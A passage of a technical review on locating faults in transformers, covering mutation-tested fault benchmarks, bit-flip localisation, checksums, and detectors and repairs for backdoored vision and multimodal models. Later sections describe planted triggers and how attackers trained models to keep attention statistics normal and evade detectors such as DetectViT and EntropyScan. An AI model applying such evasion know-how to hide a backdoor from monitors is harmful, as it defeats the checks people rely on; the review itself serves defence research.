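DEFault-bench, a benchmark from the same group as the Diffusers example, uses mutation testing, which inserts small, controlled mistakes into a working program, to produce many faults with known causes. It has 52 fault-injecting operators, each a specific change to the code or the weights. Of these, 29 target attention. They include swapping the query and key matrices, leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, letting tokens attend to a fraction of the later tokens, and reusing out-of-date keys and values. The other 23 target the rest of the transformer, for example by removing a residual connection or scaling the weights of a feed-forward block. The 52 operators cover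 45 root causes in 12 categories: the seven from the taxonomy plus embeddings, feed-forward blocks, layer normalisation, residual connections and the output layer.

Jahan and colleagues inserted one fault at a time into seven small models. Four are encoders, which process a whole text at once (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each), and three are decoders, which generate text from left to right (GPT-2, its smaller version and GPT-Neo). The largest has 125 million parameters, and none has more than 12 layers. The team varied the affected layers and the fault's severity, then fine-tuned each model on classification tasks or ordinary text.

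Fine-tuning results vary with the random seed, so a drop in accuracy may be due to chance. The team fine-tuned every faulty version five times and paired each run with a fault-free run that used the same seed. They kept a fault only if its harm was significant at the 5% level in a permutation test. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/2^5 \approx 0.031$ and the next smallest is 0.0625, so a fault passed only if all five faulty runs did worse than their partners, which would happen about once in 32 tries for a harmless change.

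Of the 4,096 inserted faults, 2,778 passed, with pass rates of 82% in encoders and 55% in decoders. The team added an equal number of correct examples, made by changing things that shouldn't matter, such as the seed or the order of the data. This gave 5,556 labelled examples, each averaged over five runs. The project took 54,850 fine-tuning runs and about 27,000 GPU-hours.

The benchmark includes only faults that measurably harmed the model's performance on its task. This selection makes the labels reliable, but it excludes the faults that are hardest to notice, those that distort attention without immediately reducing accuracy.

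### How DEFault++ reaches a diagnosis

The diagnostic tool, DEFault++, takes measurements during fine-tuning to determine, in order, whether the run is faulty, which kind of component is at fault, and what the root cause is.

For encoders, it records 15 measures in every layer, of which six describe attention:

- attention entropy
- attention mass on padding, the filler tokens that make texts equally long
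- similarity between heads
- how much the model uses each head
- the rank of the attention matrix
- leakage of attention between separate examples

For decoders, the tool records a seventh measure, the attention mass on future tokens. It also records 21 measures of gradients and weight updates, 10 of the model's general behaviour during training, and 2 of its performance on validation data.

Models differ in depth and runs differ in length, so DEFault++ reduces each measure to a fixed set of summary statistics. It uses five statistics across layers, three within each epoch (a pass through the training data) and five across the whole run. For encoders this gives

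$$5 \times \bigl(3 \times (5 \times 15 + 21 + 10) + 2\bigr) = 1600$$

features, and for decoders 1,705. Attention entropy supplies $5 \times 3 \times 5 = 75$ of the 1,600, or just under 5%. The six attention measures together supply 450.

The first of these reductions prevents DEFault++ from naming a faulty layer. Suppose the entropy of one layer in a 12-layer model falls from 2.4 nats to 0. The mean over layers falls by 0.2, whichever layer was responsible. The five statistics preserve some information about early, middle and final layers, but the tool doesn't output a layer number. The benchmark records which layers each fault affected, but the classifier doesn't have to predict them. If someone leaves out $\sqrt{d_k}$, the right answer is "score computation" whether the mistake is in layer 3 or layer 9. By the definitions used for hallucinations or training failures, this localises the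 fault to a type of part that every layer contains, without identifying the faulty layer.

The tool uses a map of how faults can spread, called the Fault Propagation Graph. Its nodes are types of component, and its edges follow the flow of data. A faulty query or key projection changes the scores, which change the attention weights, which change what the head writes to the residual stream. The value projection bypasses the scores, so it has its own edge to the head's output. In decoders, keys and values also go into the cache and affect later tokens.

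DEFault++ sorts its features into 12 groups for encoders and 13 for decoders, most of them matching a component. A small neural network turns each group into a list of 32 numbers. Then, in three rounds, each group's list is mixed with those of its neighbours in the graph:

$$\mathbf{H}' = \text{ReLU}(\hat{\mathbf{A}}\,\mathbf{H}\,W)$$

Here $\mathbf{H}$ holds the lists, $\hat{\mathbf{A}}$ records which groups are neighbours, $W$ is a learned matrix, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. After three rounds, the projection group also reflects evidence from scores, attention weights and the residual stream.

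Two further small networks use the combined result to decide whether the run is faulty and which component is involved. For the root cause, DEFault++ compares the run with a prototype of each cause in the chosen category. A prototype $\pi_r$ is the average of the training examples with root cause $r$, and the tool picks the nearest one:

$$d(\mathbf{H}, \pi_r) = \sum_{g} \lVert h_g - \pi_{r,g} \rVert^2$$

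Since the distance is a sum over groups $g$, the tool can calculate each group's contribution to the result by subtracting its distance to the winner from its distance to the runner-up. Suppose the projection group is at distance 1 from the winner and 4 from the runner-up, the attention group at 2 and 3, and the output group at 3 and 2. Their contributions are 3, 1 and −1. DEFault++ sets negative contributions to 0 and rescales the rest, which gives the projections an importance of 75% and attention 25%.

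### How well it does on inserted faults

Jahan and colleagues tested the tool on combinations of model and task that were not in its training data. That data usually included the same model on other tasks, however, so the results don't show how well the tool would work on a new model. The table gives F1 scores.

| Question | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Is the run faulty? | 0.826 | 0.909 |
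| Which kind of component? | 0.850 | 0.868 |
| Which root cause? | 0.851 | 0.867 |

Four earlier tools, which monitor a network without regard to its components, had detection F1 scores between 0.284 and 0.566 on encoders and between 0.427 and 0.702 on decoders. These are weak baselines. Half the examples are faulty, so a program that calls every run faulty would have an F1 of 0.667, better than all four tools on encoders and three of the four on decoders.

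False alarms would matter more in practice, where fewer than half of all runs are faulty. The reported precision and recall imply that DEFault++ flags about 21% of correct encoder runs and 9% of correct decoder runs. If one run in ten were faulty, roughly seven in ten encoder alarms and a little under half of decoder alarms would be false.

The root-cause scores are probably too generous. The paper's stated rule counts a root cause as correct only if the component is also correct. Yet for feed-forward faults in decoders, precision is 0.673 for the component and 1.000 for the root cause. If about a third of the runs labelled "feed-forward" belong elsewhere, their root causes must also be wrong under this rule, so root-cause precision can't be 1.000. The team most likely scored root causes only for runs already in the right category. If so, and if the component scores likewise cover only runs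 already detected as faulty, multiplying the three recall figures suggests that the tool gets everything right in roughly 57% of faulty encoder runs and 64% of faulty decoder runs.

Faults in the query, key and value projections were the hardest to trace to a root cause. The tool's F1 was 0.765 for encoders and 0.646 for decoders, where it found 59% of the causes. Jahan and colleagues suggest that several of these faults change alignment, scores and weight updates in similar ways.

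The labels in DEFault-bench may add to the difficulty, because a single root cause, faulty initialisation, covers query, key and value matrices that have been set to zero. In a model with no bias terms (constants added after a matrix multiplication), setting a layer's query or key matrix to zero makes all its scores 0, so attention spreads evenly and entropy rises to its maximum. Setting the value matrix to zero leaves that layer's attention weights and entropy unchanged. The prototype for faulty initialisation is therefore an average of very different patterns.

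Some of the other categories have few examples, so their scores could change a good deal with a different sample. Cache faults have only 18 examples for five root causes, and variant faults have 25 in encoders and 23 in decoders.

### What the ablations reveal about attention measures

The team retrained DEFault++ without parts of its design. Removing the exchange of information along the graph lowered the component score from 0.850 to 0.742 for encoders and from 0.868 to 0.788 for decoders. Replacing the graph with a randomly rewired one lowered it almost as much, to 0.770 and 0.807, so the benefit comes mostly from connecting the right components. Detection fell less, to 0.782 and 0.890. Root-cause diagnosis depended more on a training term that pushes apart examples with different causes. Removing that term lowered F1 from 0.851 to 0.756 for encoders and from 0.867 to 0.781 for decoders.

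None of these experiments removes the attention measures or uses them alone, because the ablations change only how the full set of measurements is organised. The results therefore don't show how much entropy contributes to the scores of 0.826 and 0.909. Testing three more classifiers would help: one with only the attention measures, one with everything else, and one with only validation performance, since every fault in the benchmark had harmed the model's performance.

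A separate experiment tested whether the feature groups that DEFault++ reports as evidence drive its choice of root cause. For each diagnosis, the team removed the two most important groups and measured the gap between the nearest and second-nearest prototypes. The gap shrank more than when they removed two random groups. But a group's importance is defined as its contribution to that same gap. If removing a group only drops its term from the sum, then removing the top two groups shrinks the gap most by definition.

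Even a high importance for the attention group wouldn't isolate entropy's contribution. By the time the tool calculates importance, each group's numbers already contain information from its neighbours, so a fault in the projections could affect the attention group's numbers even if none of the six attention measures had changed. Jahan and colleagues treat the graph's edges as plausible paths and don't present the reported evidence as a causal explanation.

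### Real bugs and the people who fix them

The team also collected 20 bug reports from open-source projects and reproduced 11 of the bugs. DEFault++ detected 8 of the 11, identifying the right component for all 8 and the right root cause for 4. One of the three missed bugs caused a crash before the tool could record anything. Another depended on how the software lays out data in memory, and the third appeared only during text generation, whereas the tool takes its measurements during fine-tuning.

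For the eight detected bugs, the leading piece of evidence was as follows.

| Bug | Leading measurement | Root cause correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Mask, in JAX | Attention mass on padding | Yes |
| Mask, in PyTorch | Attention mass on future tokens | Yes |
| Positions, in BERT's cache | Sensitivity to position | No |
| Positions, in a second model | Similarity between heads | No |
| Projections, in AI Edge Torch | Scores before the softmax | Yes |
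| Projections, in Diffusers | Size of the projections' updates | Yes |
| Cache | Behaviour of the cache | No |
| Variant of attention | Attention entropy | No |

Attention measures performed best in four of the eight cases. They were most useful for the two mask bugs, because the correct value is known exactly. A token should give no attention to padding or future tokens, so any mass above 0 is wrong, regardless of the model, layer or text. This check needs no comparison run, unlike entropy, which has no fixed correct value.

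In the one case where entropy was the leading signal, the bug had given the wrong layers a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to its near neighbours. DEFault++ detected a fault in the attention variant but misidentified its cause. Per-layer entropy alone might have done better. A layer restricted to 128 tokens can't have an entropy above $\log 128 = 4.85$ nats, so a reading of 6 nats would mean the layer is not restricted. The developer needed the layer number, which the tool's summary statistics discard.

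The BERT cache bug is a real fault, but it is also the first example in the taxonomy from which the team derived its attention operators, so it is not an independent test of whether the operators cover uncatalogued faults.

For the Diffusers bug, 73% of the importance fell on the projection group and the gradient group. The tool had learned the root cause, parameters that training fails to reach, from models with frozen projections, and it identified the same cause here because the projections hardly changed. Jahan and colleagues describe the Diffusers case as the opposite of the frozen one, because gradients flow to parameters that the model no longer uses. However, parameters that play no part in computing the loss receive no gradient from it, which is probably why the tool gave both cases the same diagnosis. The paper also reports that the loss falls during such a run, which is puzzling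 because nothing should make it fall if only the LoRA matrices are being trained.

A final experiment tested whether the diagnoses help people choose the right repair. Twenty-one participants, most of whom had debugged transformers before, each chose a repair for four real bugs. They saw the logs and other evidence for all four bugs, and the DEFault++ diagnosis for two of them. They chose correctly in 35 of 42 cases (83.3%) with the diagnosis, compared with 24 of 42 (57.1%) without it.

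The diagnosis had the right component for all four bugs but the right root cause only for the mask bug, where accuracy rose from 67% to 100%. Accuracy also rose when the diagnosed root cause was wrong, from 44% to 83% for the BERT bug and from 58% to 89% for the cache bug, but only from 56% to 67% for the sliding-window bug. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing the component. No participant saw a false alarm or a diagnosis with the wrong component, so the study didn't measure the harm from either. Each condition had only 9 to 12 people per bug, and the team treats the results as descriptive.

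### Finding the layer with a flipped bit

Even when the code is correct, stored weights can be corrupted by ageing hardware, cosmic radiation or an attack such as Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. A single flipped bit can ruin a model with billions of parameters. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) proposes two ways to find the damaged layer, which it calls a block, without using attention weights.

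If no clean copy of the model exists, BitFlipScope turns each block's contribution to the residual stream up and down and watches the loss:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \alpha F_i(h_i)$$

Here $F_i(h_i)$ is everything that block $i$ adds to the stream, and $\alpha$ is normally 1. The method tries eight values of $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 1.4 and adds up the absolute changes in loss to get the block's sensitivity score. It then measures how far each score lies from the median, in units of the typical spread between blocks, and flags any block whose distance exceeds 6.

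Karamat and colleagues flipped one bit at a time in 8-bit versions of LLaMA 3.2 3B and LLaMA 3.1 8B, in four blocks of each. The damaged block had the highest score in all eight cases. The loss got much worse when they turned that block up and improved when they turned it down. They used 256 multiple-choice questions per test and found that 64 were enough for the smaller model. In two further tests with two damaged blocks, they used the method to find one, switched it off and then found the other.

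The method intervenes in the model as well as measuring it. If the model improves when one block contributes less, that block is doing harm. Switching the block off entirely raised accuracy from 3.2% to 51% in the smaller model, which had scored 61% before the damage, and from 3.9% to 56% in the larger one, which had scored 69%. None of the attention measures discussed so far has such direct evidence about a specific layer.

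The score does throw away some of that evidence by ignoring the sign of each change. In this invented example, the last two blocks get the same score:

| Block | Change in loss at $\alpha = 0.6$ | Change at $\alpha = 1.4$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, minor role | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.2 |
| Healthy, essential role | +0.8 | +0.5 | 1.3 |
| Damaged | −0.4 | +0.9 | 1.3 |

The model would perform worse without the second block and better without the third. Keeping the sign would distinguish the two. The problem may be rare, since no block of an undamaged LLaMA 3.2 3B exceeded even a threshold of 3, though Karamat and colleagues don't report the number of runs.

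The conditions were also favourable because the team chose bits that an attack algorithm had identified as especially damaging. Accuracy fell to 3 or 4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A bit that lowered accuracy by two points would produce a much weaker signal. Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a true success rate of about 70%.

When a clean copy of the model is available, BitFlipScope runs the clean and damaged models on the same text and compares the vectors in the residual stream after each block. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Rounding makes even two clean runs differ slightly, so the method first measures that variation. The first block where the difference exceeds it is the damaged one. In three examples from the smaller model, similarity at the damaged block was between 0.81 and 0.85.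 The method then compares the parts within the block and checks their stored weights for the altered bit. It found the right part at every location tested, including the query, key and value projections and the feed-forward weights.

This is the same comparison with a clean copy described earlier, but it uses the residual stream instead of attention weights. The residual stream is better for this because it differs at the damaged block itself, whichever part of the block is damaged.

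Karamat and colleagues calculate that their search needs about 112 times fewer comparisons than checking every weight. But running the clean model requires loading all its weights anyway. With those weights in memory, one could compare a checksum of each weight matrix across the two models and find the damaged matrix without running either model.

### Checksums and curvature

Some hardware errors corrupt a calculation but leave the stored weights intact. In *ATTNChecker*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2024) deal with such errors when they produce infinite, undefined or extremely large numbers during training. They inserted single errors into BERT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa and traced how the errors spread through attention. An infinite value in the queries corrupts one row of the score table, which belongs to one token. An infinite value in the keys corrupts one column, and the softmax then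 spoils the whole table because every row contains an entry from that column. Infinite values in the queries, keys or values made the loss undefined in at least 85% of cases, and usually in all of them. Training can't continue once the loss is undefined.

The remedy is a checksum on each matrix multiplication. Suppose a column of the result should be 2, 5 and 3. Its plain sum is 10, and its sum weighted by row number is $1\times2 + 2\times5 + 3\times3 = 21$. Both sums can be computed from the input matrices alone. If the 5 turns into a 9, the sums become 14 and 29, which are too high by 4 and 8. Dividing 8 by 4 gives the row number, 2, and subtracting 4 from that row's value corrects the error. The division fails when a value is infinite, so Liang and colleagues developed a version that can handle extreme values. It detected and corrected all the extreme errors they inserted and lengthened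 training by about 7% on average.

Entropy can't replace checksums for locating these errors. If one score becomes extremely large but stays finite, the softmax puts all the weight on one token and entropy falls to 0, which looks the same as a healthy head attending to a sink or as entropy collapse. If the error is in the multiplication by the values, the attention weights don't change, so neither does their entropy. A checksum locates the exact corrupted number in both cases. But checksums don't detect a missing division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, because the matrix multiplications are still correct.

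Jahan and Rahman (2025), in *Can Hessian-Based Insights Support Fault Diagnosis in Attention-based Models?*, look at the loss instead. The Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal, summarises the curvature over all directions. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the trace was −2.24 for the query projection, 3.12 for the key projection and 1.75 for the output projection. The researchers call the query projection fragile because its trace is negative. When they added noise to the weights, the loss fluctuated for the query projection and stayed stable for the other two, which supports that reading. The method also covers output projections, which don't affect the attention weights of their own layer, and can measure how strongly two sets of weights interact.

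In an older network that applies attention first to words and then to sentences, noise in the word-level attention raised the share of inconsistent predictions from 5% to 30%. Lowering the learning rate for those weights reduced it to 10%. The researchers did not try the same change on other weights, and they made only one normal and one disturbed run per setup. A negative trace marks a place where the loss curves downwards on balance. It isn't a defect, and the unmodified DistilBERT had one in its query projection. The study therefore measures which parts of a working model are sensitive to damage, which helps in deciding what to monitor but doesn't identify a part that is already broken.

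## Planted triggers and misleading marks in images

Researchers know where the problem is in the input when they study a planted trigger or a misleading mark, whereas with a coding mistake or a flipped bit they know where the fault is in the network. A backdoored model works normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give an output that an attacker chose. A misleading mark can do similar harm without an attacker. If a hospital stamps its code on every X-ray and treats an unusually large number of pneumonia patients, a model may learn to associate the code with pneumonia.

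When an image contains a planted trigger or a misleading mark, researchers can label the patches it covers and add up each head's attention mass on them, which they can't do with a hallucinated table. This identifies only the heads that attend to the trigger or mark, and those heads may have no effect on the output.

### Text in the corner of a chest X-ray

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched for heads that attend to such text in ViT-Base/16, an image transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, pre-trained on ordinary photographs. The model divides each picture into 196 patches and adds a summary token, whose final vector serves for classification. They took four measures of the summary token's attention in each head:

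- entropy over the patches
- average attention distance, which separates heads that attend locally from those that attend far away
- peak weight on any single patch
- the corner/lung ratio, which is the average weight in the top-left block of 3 × 3 patches divided by the average weight in the central 6 × 6 block

Entropy was below 3 nats in only three heads, all in layers 7 to 9. In layers 1 to 6, the average was between 5.0 and 5.2 nats, close to the maximum of 5.28.

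| Head | Entropy, in nats | Peak weight | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, head 2 | 2.97 | 0.094 | 2.00 |
| Layer 8, head 10 | 2.88 | 0.346 | 6.18 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | 2.91 | 0.090 | 2.28 |

The three entropies are almost the same, but head 10 in layer 8 has nearly four times the peak weight of the other two. No other head in the model had a peak weight above 0.124, so Muhumuza and Kalenzi used peak weight as their main sign of an abnormal head. Entropy doesn't show the difference because different attention patterns can all have an entropy of about 2.9 nats. A head that attends evenly to 18 patches has an entropy of 2.89 nats and a peak weight of 0.06. A head that puts 0.346 of its attention on a single patch and spreads the rest evenly over 30 others has an entropy of 2.87 nats.

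The peak of 0.346 comes from the first X-ray they examined, where the head attended to text in the top-left corner. They then measured the head's corner/lung ratio on 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection and called its attention spurious if the ratio was above 2. The head's attention was spurious on 123 images, where the ratio averaged 57.5, compared with 0.77 on the other 77.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi emphasise that the two groups don't overlap and differ significantly (p < 0.0001). Both results follow from the method, which used the same ratio to form the groups and to compare them. The average ratio of 57.5 also makes the corner seem more dominant than it was. It is so high mainly because the lungs received almost none of the head's attention. In the 123 images, the nine corner patches received about 15% of that attention, compared with 4.6% if it were spread evenly.

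Editing the images gave better evidence. When the researchers covered the corner with flat grey, attention to it rose, apparently because the grey square contrasted with its surroundings, so they filled the corner with realistic tissue texture instead. Attention to the corner then fell in 158 of the 200 images, and attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the spurious group but stayed level (0.99) in the other. The contents of the corner therefore affect where this head attends.

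### What happened when researchers removed the heads

Muhumuza and Kalenzi found the head in a model that was not trained to diagnose X-rays, so they removed it from two other classifiers fine-tuned to do so. If the head carried a misleading signal from the text, removing it should have changed more diagnoses in the spurious group.

| Heads removed | Classifier | Diagnoses changed, spurious group | Diagnoses changed, other images | p |
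|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 10 | Five classes | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Layer 8, head 10 | Pneumonia only | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| All three | Five classes | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many components carry the signal, so the model does not need these three heads. They call the result a causally verified circuit that tests of the output do not detect. A simpler explanation is that the head has little influence on the diagnosis. They argue that removing all three heads rules this out, but they report no corner/lung ratio for the other two, which may not attend to the text.

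The study also doesn't establish that the text affects the diagnoses. Running the classifiers on the edited X-rays would test this. If the diagnoses stayed the same without the text, the classifiers would not be using it as a shortcut, through this head or any other. The head was already present in a model trained on photographs, so it can't have learned from X-ray labels that the text predicts disease. It may just respond to sharp local contrast, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi call it a corner-contrast detector.

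In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and can misclassify an object when another object's name is written on the picture. To find the heads involved, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured the share of each head's attention to the image that fell on that area. In the smallest model, the high-scoring heads were all in the second half of the layers.

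They then removed heads in order of this score, leaving a head out only if its removal improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text. In five sizes of CLIP, removing at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy on such pictures by 17 to 22 percentage points and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures from the same collection by less than one point. In a version of CLIP for classifying skin lesions, misleading text lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and removing heads recovered up to 19 points.

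Hufe and colleagues also changed where the selected heads attended without removing them. As they moved more of the heads' attention from the image to the summary token, the written word became less likely to determine the answer. This is strong evidence that attention in these heads, as a group, carries the text into the prediction. Attention mass helped them choose which heads to test, but they used the change in accuracy to decide which ones to remove.

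### Entropy that differs between heads

A trigger can also make some heads narrow their attention while others widen it. The average entropy of the layer may then hardly change. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, therefore measure how much entropy varies between the heads of a layer. They rescale each head's weights on the image patches to sum to 1, calculate Shannon entropy, and take the variance over the layer's $R$ heads. The score for the image is the highest variance in any layer:

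$$v^{(l)} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{h=1}^{R}\left(H_h^{(l)} - \bar{H}^{(l)}\right)^2, \qquad S_{\text{var}} = \max_l v^{(l)}$$

Suppose a layer has four heads, each of which spreads its attention evenly over some number of patches.

| Head | Patches, clean image | Entropy | Patches, triggered image | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2.89 | 80 | 4.38 |
| B | 20 | 3.00 | 80 | 4.38 |
| C | 20 | 3.00 | 5 | 1.61 |
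| D | 22 | 3.09 | 5 | 1.61 |
| Mean | | 2.99 | | 3.00 |
| Variance | | 0.005 | | 1.92 |

The mean rises by less than 0.01 nats, but the variance increases almost 400-fold. Huang and colleagues saw this kind of split, which they call partial hijacking, with faint triggers that cover the whole image. Some heads attended broadly to nearly all the affected patches, while others concentrated on the few where the pattern was most visible.

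A conspicuous patch can instead draw every head's attention to the same place. If all four heads put their full weight on one patch, every entropy is 0, so the variance across heads is also 0, lower than for the clean image. DetectViT therefore uses a second score, the average similarity between the attention patterns of a layer's heads, and again takes the maximum over layers. It flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above that score's average on a small set of clean images.

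Taking the maximum prevents the other layers from diluting a strong signal in one layer, but it can hide a change in a layer whose variance is normally low. If layer 20 usually has a variance of 1.0, a rise in layer 5 from 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't affect the score. Comparing each layer with its own normal range would avoid this but require more comparisons.

Huang and colleagues tested four backdoored systems and set the thresholds using 128 pictures of plants and animals. The table gives the share of triggered images detected, then the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

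| Trigger and model | Entropy variance alone | Similarity alone | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, DeiT-T | 80.4% / 1.1% | 100% / 0.5% | 100% / 1.6% |
| Several patches, DeiT-S | 44.2% / 1.8% | 90.4% / 4.2% | 90.8% / 5.9% |
| Patch, CLIP | 89.5% / 0.2% | 100% / 0.02% | 100% / 0.2% |
| Faint pattern, LLaVA-1.5 | 96.0% / 3.0% | 0% / 0% | 96.0% / 3.0% |

Entropy variance was essential only for the faint pattern, where the average peak variance was 2.26 for triggered images and 1.04 for clean ones. For the patches, detection relied almost entirely on the similarity score.

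The false alarms would be a problem where triggers are rare. In the LLaVA test, 5% of the images contained the trigger, and the reported rates imply 96 correct alarms and 57 false ones. If only one image in 1,000 contained it, about 97% of alarms would be false. The false alarm rate also depends on the calibration images. When calibrated on 128 pictures of food instead of plants and animals, DetectViT wrongly flagged 9.4% of clean images for DeiT-T and 8.5% for CLIP, so normal variance depends partly on the kind of picture.

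DetectViT doesn't locate the fault within the network. Its scores tended to peak in deep layers, but Huang and colleagues did not remove any layer or head to see whether the attack then failed. The DeiT-S backdoor shows that a peak can mislead, because the attacker had changed only the classification head, which turns the encoder's output into a label. The trigger still produced abnormal attention in the encoder, so DetectViT detected most of the attacks. But an engineer who replaced the encoder's most abnormal layer would have replaced a part that the attacker hadn't altered.

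### Redistributing attention while the model runs

*AtPatch* (Weng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond detection by repairing attention while the model runs. It examines the columns of the attention table, each of which holds the weights one token receives from all the others. A trigger that dominates the model's attention therefore shows up as a column of unusually large values.

1. AtPatch averages a layer's attention tables over its heads.
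2. A small neural network, trained beforehand, gives each column a probability of being abnormal. AtPatch flags those above 0.1.
3. It replaces each flagged column with the average column for the same position on clean inputs.
4. It rescales the other weights in each row so that the row again sums to 1, and the model continues.

If a token gives the flagged column $k$ the weight $a_k$, and the clean average is $q_k$, the new weights are

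$$a'_k = q_k, \qquad a'_j = a_j\,\frac{1-q_k}{1-a_k} \quad \text{for } j \ne k$$

Suppose a token gives the trigger 0.71 of its attention, where 0.01 is normal. AtPatch lowers the 0.71 to 0.01 and multiplies the other weights by 0.99/0.29, or about 3.4. A patch of the real object that had received 0.10 now receives 0.34. If AtPatch flags no column, it leaves attention unchanged.

Weng and colleagues tested three types of backdoor in models trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, using a different image transformer for each dataset. On average, AtPatch reduced the attacks' success rate from 98.83% to 0.46%, while accuracy on clean images went from 88.92% to 88.85%. Three earlier methods, which prune, isolate or adjust neurons, left success rates of 7.6% to 9.5% and lowered accuracy to between 69% and 75%.

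AtPatch was also tested on models that make predictions about people from the Census, COMPAS and Bank datasets, where the abnormal columns were those of protected attributes such as race, gender and age. With AtPatch, the share of predictions that changed when only a protected attribute changed fell from 9.93% to 0.04%, again with almost no loss of accuracy. In a text model that classified film reviews, AtPatch reduced a backdoor's success rate from 97.9% to 0.7%.

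Weng and colleagues tested AtPatch against a control that D-LEAF lacked, replacing one to three columns at random. In one MNIST model, the attack succeeded 89.3% of the time with random columns and 0.9% when the detector chose them, so the choice of columns matters. Rescaling also matters, since the attack's success rate in one CIFAR-10 model was 22.4% without it and 0.6% with it.

However, the columns correspond to positions in the input. Averaging over heads removes any information about which head was responsible, and AtPatch corrects every layer where it flags a column. The repair is similar to hiding the trigger from the rest of the image, so it should work wherever the network stores the backdoor.

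The same caution applies to the experiment that motivated the method. Weng and colleagues took 100 successful attacks on an MNIST model and set the trigger's attention columns to zero, after which only 3 still succeeded. When they zeroed other columns one at a time, an average of 99.3 succeeded. They attribute the attacks to over-attention because the trigger's columns had an average weight of 0.71. But zeroing a column blocks everything that other tokens receive from that position, whether its weights were large or small, so the test shows that the trigger acts through attention but not that the excess attention is the fault. A better test would lower the weights to a normal level without removing them. AtPatch does something close to this when it runs, so its success is stronger evidence that the excess matters.

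### When nobody knows what to look for

AtPatch requires at least an approximate version of the trigger. Before training the detector, Weng and colleagues use an existing technique to reconstruct the likely trigger from the model, then label the columns it covers. A detector trained on MNIST also worked on Fashion-MNIST, so it can handle some change in the images. A new kind of trigger would require repeating the reconstruction and retraining the detector.

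The heads that Hufe and colleagues found generalize better. They identified the heads using text at the bottom of the image, but removing them also raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points on a set of photographs with real misleading text. A known mark can therefore help find heads that matter when the same kind of mark appears elsewhere, though it won't find the heads behind a different kind of error.

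Like DetectViT, *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs no information about the trigger, and it doesn't need a triggered image either. It checks a whole model that reads images, using 200 clean photographs and the developer's original version of the model. For each photograph, it rescales the attention weights on the image tokens and uses the rescaled weights $p_j$ to compute $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$, the measure of spread used in Head Entropy. It does this for every head in the first layer of the language model, then averages over heads and generated tokens. It measures how far each photograph's value is from the original model's typical value and calculates an AUROC, here the chance that a random photograph deviates more in the suspect model than in the original. EntropyScan flags the model if the AUROC is at least 0.8.

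In a test with 96 backdoored and 96 clean models, EntropyScan detected 97.3% of the backdoored ones on average and raised no false alarms. Ge and colleagues had fine-tuned the clean models with the same settings, so EntropyScan was not just detecting fine-tuning. It worked less well on weak backdoors. When one type of attack succeeded only 16% of the time, the average AUROC was 0.77, below the threshold.

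The first layer gave the best detection for 80 of the 96 backdoored models, and the signal weakened in deeper layers. The backdoor may still be elsewhere, because the first layer receives its image tokens from the vision encoder, and changes to the encoder could alter that layer's attention even if its own weights were intact. Ge and colleagues did not test this by restoring one part of the model at a time.

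*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) uses entropy to find poisoned examples in a training set. At certain layers, attention entropy over the image forms two clusters, with poisoned examples usually in the lower-entropy one. The method selects the layers where the clusters are most distinct, since these are the most useful for sorting the examples, but they are not necessarily where the model stores the backdoor.

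All three methods can detect an unknown trigger, but they rely on backdoors having a strong and repeatable effect on attention. Ordinary errors often have no such effect. For example, Wang, Yang and colleagues found that real and hallucinated objects received similar amounts of attention. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DetectViT fails when the trigger is a natural feature of the image rather than an artificial pattern. That case is the closest to an ordinary error, so high detection rates for planted triggers give little reason to expect similar rates for hallucinations.

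### When an attacker keeps attention normal

An attacker who knows the diagnostic can train the backdoored model to keep its attention scores in the normal range. Huang and colleagues tried this against DetectViT. For the faint pattern in LLaVA-1.5, keeping entropy variance normal reduced detection from 96% to 0%, but the attack's success rate also fell from 99% to 35%. Captions of clean images were almost as good as before. Keeping both scores normal lowered the success rate to 11%. In CLIP, keeping both normal reduced detection from 100% to 0.3% and attack success from almost 100% to 15%. In DeiT-T, the attack still worked every time, but DetectViT still detected it and accuracy on clean images fell from 83% to 41%.

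The evidence supports the claim that suppressing the signals makes the attack less successful, but not Huang and colleagues' stronger conclusion that it destroys the attack. An attack that succeeds 35% of the time and is never detected could still do serious harm. EntropyScan held up better in a similar test, where its average AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.81 and attack success fell from 81% to 70%. But 0.81 is barely above the threshold, so some individual models may have escaped detection. Weng and colleagues did not test AtPatch against an attacker who tries to evade it.

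Normal attention is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean, especially if the attacker could have known about the test. A backdoor that acts mainly through the heads' outputs or the feed-forward blocks might also barely change any of these scores.

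## Testing whether the flagged component caused the error

Abnormal attention in a layer doesn't prove that the layer caused an error. To test whether it did, a researcher has to change the layer and run the model again. There are several ways to change the layer, and they support different conclusions.

### Removing a component

Ablation replaces a component's output and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The replacement can be:

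- zeros (zero ablation)
- the component's average output over many inputs (mean ablation)
- its output on another, randomly chosen input (resample ablation), usually repeated with several inputs because a single draw is noisy

All three remove what the component contributed about this particular input. Zeros also remove whatever it contributes to every input.

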